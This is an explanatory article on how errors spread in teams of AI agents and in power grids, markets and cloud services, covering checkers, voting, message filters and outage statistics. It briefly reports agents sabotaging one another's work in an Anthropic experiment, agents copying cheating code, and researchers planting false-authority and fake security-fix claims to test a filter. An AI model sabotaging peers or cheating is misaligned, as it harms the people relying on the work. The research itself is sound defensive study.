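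Matching details are weaker evidence of copying among AI agents than among people. If 18 programmers gave their work the same unusual name, they would almost certainly have copied it, but Anthropic's 18 agents did so without copying. Researchers therefore need to know what each agent had seen. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) uses such a record for thousands of agents that helped one another pass a timed test through a small public wiki in June 2026. The record includes what each agent wrote and what it could see beforehand, so researchers can rule out copying when a choice was not yet visible to the agent.

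Exponential growth in the number of faulty agents is an even less reliable sign of a cascade. Suppose a fifth of all agents have the same fault and the number of agents in use doubles every month. The number of faulty agents then also doubles every month, even though none of them affects another. The share of agents with the fault stays at 20 percent, whereas in a cascade it would rise.

Agents can make the same mistake independently and then make it worse through their interactions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, a mistake that none had learned from another. They then began to sabotage one another's work, which gave each agent real grounds for suspicion and led to more aggressive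 sabotage. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

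## Can checking keep errors from growing, and at what cost?

A check can stop exponential growth by lowering the gain below 1. In a chain with a gain of 1.2 and a new error of 1 at every step, the total error grows exponentially. If a checker removes 30 percent of the inherited error at each step, the gain falls to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the total stays below 1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25 however long the chain is.

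| Share of inherited error removed at each step | Gain | Error after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 187 | 414 million |
| 10% | 1.08 | 46 | 27,485 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 14 | 24.6 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 6.1 | 6.25 |

An imperfect check can make errors shrink, but with a gain of g it must remove more than 1 − 1/g of the error, which is one sixth when g is 1.2. The same formula applies to an error that spreads between agents, so if the spread number is 3, a filter must stop more than two thirds of the adoptions.

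Checks also have to be frequent enough. If the checker removes 30 percent of the error but runs only every second step, the gain over two steps is 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.008, so the error still grows exponentially, though very slowly.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can accept wrong work (a missed error) or reject right work (a false alarm). Missed errors have more effect on the kind of growth because they push the gain back up. A false alarm takes time, and it adds fresh error if the agent replaces correct work with something worse. In the example above, increasing the fresh error from 1 to 1.5 raises the ceiling from 6.25 to 9.4 but doesn't remove it.

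Real checkers often accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which a language model checked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. In another test, a specialised checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

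Suppose an agent answers 80 percent of questions correctly and tries again whenever the MATH-500 checker rejects its answer. About 9 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong, down from 20 percent without the checker. The same checker is much less useful on harder questions. If the agent is right only 20 percent of the time, 62 percent of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

More attempts do not solve this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for an agent that makes N attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a right answer is

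(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches its upper limit of a/s, which is 91 percent in the example with the better agent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which an answer that passed only after many failed attempts was more likely to be an error the check had missed.

When errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the checker is fairly accurate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether citations are real. If 2 percent of citations are faulty, only one in every 6 to 10 alarms is correct for the most precise models, and about one in 35 to 39 for the least precise. Giving the models search tools made this worse in one common design. The models with tools caught 97 to 99 percent of the bad citations but raised false alarms on 43 to 48 percent of the good ones. They tended to flag a citation as soon as any one database had no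 match for it. A simple rule-based checker caught 82 percent of the bad citations and raised false alarms on 5 percent of the good ones.

Someone then has to sort the alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents to write and check economic theory, notes that this sorting can also go wrong.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

*Theorist Toolbox* treats missed errors as the greater danger, especially when the author and the checker accept the same false lemma. Adding checkers of the same kind may not help. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

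Adding judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge accepts 90 percent of those. Of the wrong answers, 40 percent look plausible, and each judge accepts 70 percent of those and none of the rest. With one judge, 76 percent of the accepted answers are right. A large panel that decides by majority accepts every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, so the share falls to 71 percent.

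Iyengar proves that this happens whenever a majority vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a team can't know in advance whether more judges will help. Iyengar recommends first testing the agents and checkers on a small set of tasks with known answers. Plans based on these tests came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible use of the budget, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

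### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In lectures printed in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. He assumed that each part gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

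The basic construction runs three copies of a machine on the same input and passes their outputs to a part that reports the majority. That part can fail too. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the chance that the reported result is wrong is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second term, the error inherited from the inputs, is the important one. In an ordinary network, where a mistake in any of three inputs could spoil the output, the chance of error could be as high as ε + 3η, so the inherited error could triple at every layer. With three copies of the same signal, two have to fail together to spoil the result, so the inherited error is only about 3η². With ε at 1 percent, raising η from 1 to 2 percent adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a wrong result.

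Repeating this step many times keeps errors from growing out of control only if ε is below one sixth. The chance of error then settles close to ε itself, for example at 1.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. If ε is one sixth or more, the chance of error drifts towards 50 percent, where the output carries no information.

This part of the argument was a sketch, because a real network does not always have three copies of a signal where it needs them. Von Neumann's full proof required ε below 0.73 percent and roughly tripled the number of parts for every additional layer. At that rate, a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts.

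A second design avoided that rapid growth. It replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, which counted as "yes" if at least 93 percent of them were on and "no" if at most 7 percent were. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffled the wires and took the majority value within small groups. If 10 percent of the wires were wrong, a stage with perfect parts and groups of three would reduce that to 2.8 percent.

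This design worked only if ε was below 1.07 percent. With an ε of 0.5 percent, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of 5,000 wires would fail about 4 times in a million operations, and one of 10,000 wires less than twice in 10 billion. A computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles a quarter larger would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable.

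Both designs depend on errors being independent. Wires from the same source tend to be wrong together, and without shuffling, their errors can reinforce one another. Von Neumann also pointed out that if the final answer comes from a single part, the machine can never be more reliable than that part. Similarly, a team of agents can't be more reliable than the agent that writes the final report, unless something checks the report.

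Gacs and Reif (1988) report that a circuit that would need n perfect parts needs a number of unreliable ones proportional to n log n. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, worked out the exact noise threshold for reliable computation in a broad class of designs. By then the question was much less urgent in practice because digital hardware had become almost free of errors, as McCourt (2026) notes in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*.

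Language models have made it practical again. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a similar threshold for problem-solving, but one that depends on the quality of the checker instead of the quality of the parts. It measures that quality by how much more likely the checker is to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and finds that correlated errors limit the benefit.

### Voting at every step

A run of 1,000 steps with a 1 percent error rate per step succeeds only 0.004 percent of the time. The MATH-500 checker described above, used alone, would lower the error rate per step to 0.4 percent, but the run would still succeed only about 2 percent of the time.

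Now suppose that several agents do each step independently and the majority answer goes forward:

| Votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

Each extra pair of votes makes a wrong step about 30 times less likely. A run 30 times as long therefore needs one more pair of votes at each step to stay about as reliable, and a run 900 times as long needs two more pairs. The number of votes per step thus grows with the logarithm of the run's length. The total grows a little faster than the length, from 5,000 votes for 1,000 steps to 9 million for a million steps.

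The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each completed the whole 1,000-step run and voted only on the result, they would almost certainly all be wrong.

A reliable test of each step would require fewer attempts than voting, because the agent would have to repeat only the steps that failed. It would need about 1,010 attempts for 1,000 steps, compared with 5,000 votes, although the tests would also take resources to run. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference is unavoidable for tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error. For n steps, repeated sampling without feedback then needs a number of model calls proportional to n log n, while a perfect check at each step makes the number proportional to n.

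If checks take a lot of work, it is better to run them less often and go back to the last good point when one fails. Suppose a perfect check takes as much work as ten steps, and 1 percent of steps go wrong. With a check after every step, each step of progress takes the work of 11.1 steps. With a check after every 100 steps, it takes the work of 3.0, much of it repeated after failed checks. The best spacing is about 27 steps, which brings the figure down to 1.8. Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for the best spacing and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, using a program to do the checking. The formula gave the most efficient spacing for every amount of work per check that they tried.

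### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single language model trying to solve the whole puzzle usually failed beyond five or six disks.

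The researchers gave each agent a single move to make. The agent received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. It never saw the full record of earlier moves, so neither past mistakes nor the record's length could confuse it. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

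Several copies of the small model GPT-4.1 mini answered each step, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This rule uses votes more efficiently than a fixed panel because it adds votes only when the agents disagree. With a 1 percent error rate and a lead of three, a step needs 3.06 votes on average, and about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, compared with about one in 100,000 for a fixed panel of five.

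The usual error rate in the experiment was about one in 1,000. With a lead of three votes, that implies about one wrong step in a billion. The system therefore had an expected chance of about 99.9 percent of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and it did so. It needed at least three answers per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, so disputed steps added little to that total.

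Some reasoning models made fewer errors than the small model, but using them for a million steps would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The errors were not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at one or two steps at most. This happened at many more steps when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those answers reduced the number. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, probably because the model had become confused.

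Dividing the work into single moves was essential to keeping the cost down. Agents that each make many moves seldom produce the same sequence, so a vote between them takes much longer to settle. At a 1 percent error rate, the paper's formulas imply that giving each agent 100 moves would about double the cost of a million-step run, and giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply it by more than 10,000.

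### Work that does not divide into checkable steps

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has one correct answer, a computer can instantly check whether two answers match, and the agents were given the strategy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of execution rather than insight. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, calls it "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

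Most long tasks also require agents to make the plan. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied failed runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. Most of the failures began with errors in reasoning and planning. Agents can vote correctly on every step of a wrong plan and still fail.

Voting also fails at steps that mislead most agents, just as it does on hard questions. If 1 percent of steps mislead most agents, the average error rate may be the same as in the table above, but extra votes will not fix the ten or so misleading steps in a 1,000-step run.

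Difficulty does vary this much in practice. Iyengar describes how a small model, Llama-3-8B, solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, at least one answer was right for 98 percent of the problems, but the majority answer was right for only about 43 percent.

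Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the method by letting agents propose ways to divide a task and vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but those problems also have a single correct answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step system as a case in which local checks reduce the error to almost zero. Its theory does not cover open-ended debate, where a message can be persuasive and wrong.

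Some tasks in which few steps can be checked also have few steps that need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Five votes on every action would have raised the number of calls from 98 to 490, while five votes on only those two would have raised it to 106. A check just before an action that is hard to undo can catch a mistake from any earlier step, provided the checker can see enough of the record to recognise it.

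### Filtering messages between agents

Checks inside a working team of agents have to handle ordinary prose rather than single moves. Xie and colleagues built a filter that reads every message before the next agent receives it. GPT-4o mini splits the message into separate claims, and a smaller model compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter sends the message back with the evidence and asks for a new version.

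The record often neither supports nor contradicts a claim, and the filter has three settings for this case. The fast setting passes the claim on with a warning label. The balanced setting looks up the claim if it comes from an influential agent, such as one that combines the others' work, and the strict setting looks up every such claim. The filter limits the number of rewrites so that the team cannot get stuck, and removes any claim that still contradicts the record.

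The researchers planted false claims in teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and measured the share of runs in which the final output was free of the claim:

| Protection | Final output free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
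| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

In a separate test without any protection, only 2.2 percent of final outputs were free of the claim, and a run used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. Runs with the filter therefore used roughly three to eight times as many tokens. The fast setting provided most of the benefit, since the strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fast one and raised the share of clean outputs by only five percentage points.

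AGrail's results show why evaluations should count false alarms as well as missed errors. It kept the false claim out of most final outputs but seldom left a usable result. Xie and colleagues' filter avoided this problem by removing individual claims and keeping the rest of the message.

The filter did worse than its averages on some kinds of claims. In LangGraph, the fast setting blocked only 58 percent of claims that invoked a false authority, and none of the three settings blocked more than 77 percent of claims presented as urgent security fixes. The filter also checked claims against a collection of facts that the researchers had built, and a team working on a new problem might have nothing comparable.

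Detecting errors helped little unless the filter also removed them. When the researchers had the filter detect false claims without blocking them, the runs used 34,991 tokens, but only 3.1 percent of final outputs were clean, hardly more than with no filter. In terms of gain, the team still passed on nearly the whole error. Vaid's reviewer had a similar weakness, because it rejected nearly every cheat but left the code where other agents could copy it.

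Removing an error also takes less work when it is done early. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the later a correction came, the more rounds of output the error had already affected. By then, other agents may have built the false claim into assumptions, code or criteria for judging the result, and correcting the original statement does not fix these.

How much repair work a delay adds depends on how the error spreads. If each affected piece of work leads to one more, three pieces need repair after two further steps and six after five. If each leads to 1.5 more on average, about five need repair after two steps and about 21 after five.

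## What do cascades in power grids, markets and cloud services show?

A failure can spread through a system even if no part passes on a false message. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them. When some traders sell, others may sell because the price is falling. In such cascades, the quantity that grows is usually the number of failed parts. Engineers have much longer records of these cascades than of teams of AI agents, and the records show patterns that a constant gain or spread number cannot produce.

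### Overload

Suppose four servers share 100 requests a second equally, and each can handle 30. If one fails, the other three must each take about 33, so they fail too. If each could handle 35, the other three would keep running. When n parts share a load equally, the rest survive one failure only if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(n − 1) of its normal load, which is a third for four servers and a tenth for eleven. Slightly less capacity can therefore turn a single failure into a total one, with no gradual growth in between.

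Loads in real networks are seldom equal. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated networks whose nodes (points such as power stations or internet routers) all send one unit to one another along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

where α is the spare capacity. The simulation removes one node, recalculates the routes, removes every node whose load now exceeds its capacity, and repeats this until no node is overloaded.

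Motter and Lai first tested networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When each node had 20 percent spare capacity, removing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could handle twice its initial load, removing a busy node shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20 percent. Removing a node at random did little damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. In a network where every node had three links, there was no cascade even with only 5 percent spare capacity.

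They also applied the model to a 4,941-node map of the power grid in the western United States. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with 100 percent spare capacity, while random removals caused no large cascades. Such a grid could therefore look safe after years of random breakdowns. But the model assumes that electricity follows the shortest route, which it doesn't, and that nobody reduces demand or repairs anything during the cascade.

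### Thresholds

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes cascading failures and information cascades, in which parts fail or people change their minds once enough of their neighbours have done so.

Every node starts in the "off" state. It switches on if the share of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold, and then stays on. Watts linked the nodes at random, switched on one of them, and let the others update in random order until nothing changed.

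Suppose that every node has a threshold of 18 percent. A node with five neighbours switches on as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent. A node with six neighbours needs two, because one in six is only 17 percent. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can switch it on. A cascade that begins with one node can spread through a very large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected group that extends across it. This happens when

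Σ k(k − 1) × v_k × p_k > z

where p_k is the share of nodes with k neighbours, v_k is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The k − 1 appears because a node that has just switched on can affect all its neighbours except the one that affected it. The other k appears because a node with more links is more likely to be somebody's neighbour.

Dividing the left side by z gives the spread number at the start of a cascade. With a threshold of 18 percent, it changes with the number of links as follows:

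| Average number of neighbours | Spread number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

In Watts's model, a node switches on when a large enough share of its neighbours are on. Adding links first helps a cascade and then stops it. With very few links, the network is split into separate pieces, and a cascade can't spread between them. With many, one neighbour is too small a share of the total to switch a node on. By contrast, in the epidemic model that Xie and colleagues used for teams of agents, extra links can only help an error to spread, because each sender is a separate chance of adoption.

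More links can also make the rare cascades much larger. When the average number of neighbours was close to the lower limit of 1, Watts found cascades of all sizes, with larger ones steadily rarer. Near the upper limit, almost every cascade stopped after a few nodes, but in one of 1,000 trials the entire network of 1,000 nodes switched on. An observer could not have predicted that outcome from the starting node. The cascade can reach the whole network because, once the vulnerable nodes are on, the other nodes have several neighbours that are on and switch on too.

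The condition is exact only for infinitely large networks. That one huge cascade happened in a network whose nodes had an average of 6.14 neighbours, slightly above the condition's limit of about 5.8. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that networks of 10,000 nodes sometimes switched on completely even well outside the predicted range, because a cascade can jump between separate groups of vulnerable nodes.

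If thresholds vary between nodes, large cascades become possible in more networks, because some nodes switch on very easily. If the number of neighbours varies widely from node to node, the network resists random shocks better, but a shock that starts at one of its most connected nodes is more likely to spread.

### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks in which every node depends on one node in the other. A node fails if the node it depends on fails, or if it is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network. Each round of failures in one network can cause another round in the other.

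A single random network stays largely connected as long as its nodes average more than one link, while the coupled pair needs an average of about 2.45. With an average of four links, a single network falls apart once random failures have removed 75 percent of its nodes, but the pair collapses once one of its networks has lost about 39 percent.

The coupled pair also collapses more suddenly. As damage to a single network increases, its connected part shrinks smoothly to nothing, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). In the coupled pair with four links per node, about 31 percent of nodes still work just below the critical level of damage, and almost none work just above it.

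Buldyrev and colleagues' equations also show how misleading the early course of a cascade can be. If random failures remove 40 percent of the nodes, slightly more than the pair can survive, the cascade unfolds like this:

| Stage | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Initial damage | 60% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

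The losses get smaller until each stage removes less than 1.5 percentage points, then grow again until nothing is left. An observer at the eighth stage, seven stages before the end, might think the cascade was dying out.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested these models against a physics-based simulation of power flow through the 2,383-node Polish grid. In the first comparison, the simulation and Watts's threshold model ranked five types of network in nearly the same order of robustness, but the simulation showed a more gradual change from survival to collapse.

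The effects of coupling differed much more between the models. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, coupling the grid to a communication network always made it more fragile. Korkali and colleagues' version also let a control centre use the communication network to measure overloads and reduce demand before more lines failed. Coupling then made the grid more robust, both when the communication network had perfect backup power and when its nodes sometimes lost power along with the grid. It made the grid more fragile only if the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the power node beside it, an assumption the researchers consider unrealistic. Because links can carry corrections as well as failures, a model that leaves out the corrections will make extra links look harmful.

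### What outage records show

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, studied 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They grouped successive outages into the same cascade if they were less than an hour apart, and started a new generation within the cascade if the gap was more than a minute. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84 percent had only one generation.

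*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates an average spread number of 0.28 from outage records grouped in this way. Of the recorded cascades, 0.7 percent had ten or more outages. If the average applied to every outage, a single outage would lead to about 1.4 in total, including itself, and cascades that long would be far rarer.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that cascades become more likely to continue the longer they last. A simple formula closely fits the number of generations per cascade. The share of cascades with exactly k generations is proportional to 1/k^3.02. This implies the following chances that another generation will follow:

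| Generations so far | Chance of another |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 9 | 80% |

Dobson estimates that about one cascade in 200 reaches ten generations. If the chance of continuing to the next generation had stayed at 17 percent, only about one in ten million would have done so.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. Each failure may weaken the grid and make the next more likely. Or some cascades may begin in worse conditions, and those may make up most of the cascades still going after several generations. The same selection effect can make an AI agent's average error rate seem to fall during a task. Weather is one such condition, since 3.7 percent of cascades during storms reached ten generations, compared with 0.4 percent at other times. But the chance of continuing also rose within both groups, so the difference between storms and other times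 can't fully explain the rise.

A storm can also bring down several lines without one outage causing another. The method groups outages only by time, so it counts these common-cause failures as part of a cascade. The spread number of 0.28 is therefore the average number of outages that follow each outage, including some that would have happened anyway.

The records also show that, unlike in Watts's model, failures rarely spread from neighbour to neighbour. When Dobson and colleagues compared the locations of successive generations, they found that the same line failed again in 23 percent of cases, a neighbouring line failed in 17 percent, and a line farther away failed in the other 60 percent. Half of the successive generations were more than 100 miles apart, and an eighth were more than 400. When a line fails, its current spreads over every parallel route, so a distant line may be the next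 to overload.

### Why averages mislead

Most failures in these systems are small and a few are enormous, so the average describes neither well. In Watts's 1,000 trials near the upper limit, one cascade reached all 1,000 nodes. If every other trial had stopped at the first node, the average would have been about two nodes per trial. A constant spread number of 0.5 would give the same average but would almost never produce a cascade of 1,000 nodes. Someone who saw only 500 of the trials would have had about an even chance of missing the large cascade, and could have concluded that failures did not spread.

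The sizes of real blackouts are similarly uneven. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are much more common than they would be if frequency fell exponentially with size. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* estimates that in such records the number of blackouts above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts at least ten times as large are only ten times as rare. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) also lists heavy tails in records from New Zealand, China and Norway.

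Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, show how unreliable this makes averages. They estimated what outages cost customers at five US utilities over periods of 6 to 17 years. At one utility, the costliest tenth of events each cost at least $2.40 per customer served, and the worst cost $3,523. Among that utility's high-cost events, the number costing more than c is proportional to 1/c^0.75. Raising c tenfold therefore reduces the number of events by a factor of only 5.6, so each tenfold range of cost contributes about 1.8 times as much to the total as the range below it.

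If that pattern continued without limit, the average cost would be infinite. A real utility's cost is limited, because a blackout cannot cost more than losing all power for as long as it lasts. Ahmad and Dobson set the limit at a month-long total blackout and found that the average would still be impractical to estimate. For four of the five utilities, estimating the average cost as precisely as the average logarithm of the cost would take at least 100 times as many events. They recommend reporting the logarithm together with the frequency of large events. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*, found that the average size of a blackout varies greatly from year to year, and that large blackouts carry more total risk than medium ones.

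A heavy tail does not prove that failures multiply. Carreras and colleagues interpreted the heavy tail in blackout sizes in 2004 as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps returning to a state where a small disturbance can have effects of any size. But *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces the tail to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so the size of a blackout depends heavily on which city is cut off. In the US data, blackout sizes and city sizes have very similar tails. Extreme weather is another possible source of the tail in Ahmad and Dobson's costs, since it causes many of the largest events.

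### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. While connected, many of them hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises when they disconnect. The loss of generation also changes the flow of power and leaves some transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. More power stations then reach their limits and disconnect.

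| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to the industry website Digital Substation. The first two losses were 19 seconds apart and the next came one second later, so no constant growth rate fits them. The power stations had thresholds, like Watts's nodes, but they responded to a voltage that many of them shared rather than to how many neighbours had failed.

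The grid had a defence against cascades that automatically cut off some customers. This reduces demand, which can help when there is too little generation. The defence activated in both countries but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

Earlier corrections had also used up some of the grid's safety margin. That morning, the power flows had begun to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations with measures that raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the devices that hold it down. Reconnecting them manually took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use.

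The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. The higher limit left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants could not adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to, and many protective devices had unsuitable settings. An estimate of how many failures each failure caused would leave out most of this, because the grid's condition before the first failure largely determined what followed.

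### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can form a feedback loop like the one between the two Amazon booksellers, but within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes, then recovered most of that second fall almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the events.

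At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts but soon began to sell them, often to one another. This trading brought in few lasting buyers but raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

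Under the 9 percent rule, volume in a simplified market with no other trading would rise from minute to minute if each contract the program sold changed hands more than about 11 times. With 12 trades per contract, for example, the gain would be 0.09 × 12 = 1.08. Real markets have many other buyers and sellers, so this calculation illustrates the feedback loop but does not estimate its strength.

In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell by 1.7 percent in those seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause stopped the fall even though the fund's program, which the inquiry saw as the trigger, kept selling until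 about 2:51.

The damage to individual shares lasted longer. As many firms withdrew from the market, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier values.

The causes remain in dispute. The exchange's operator objected to the emphasis on one seller and pointed out that the fund's orders were less than 9 percent of the volume while its program was running. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, behaviour that was harmless on ordinary days helped deepen the fall when selling was unusually heavy. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said that this had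 contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea does not establish how much those orders contributed to the crash.

### A cloud outage that outlasted its trigger

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software over the internet. In October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025), users lost access to ChatGPT, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet* counts 142 affected AWS services.

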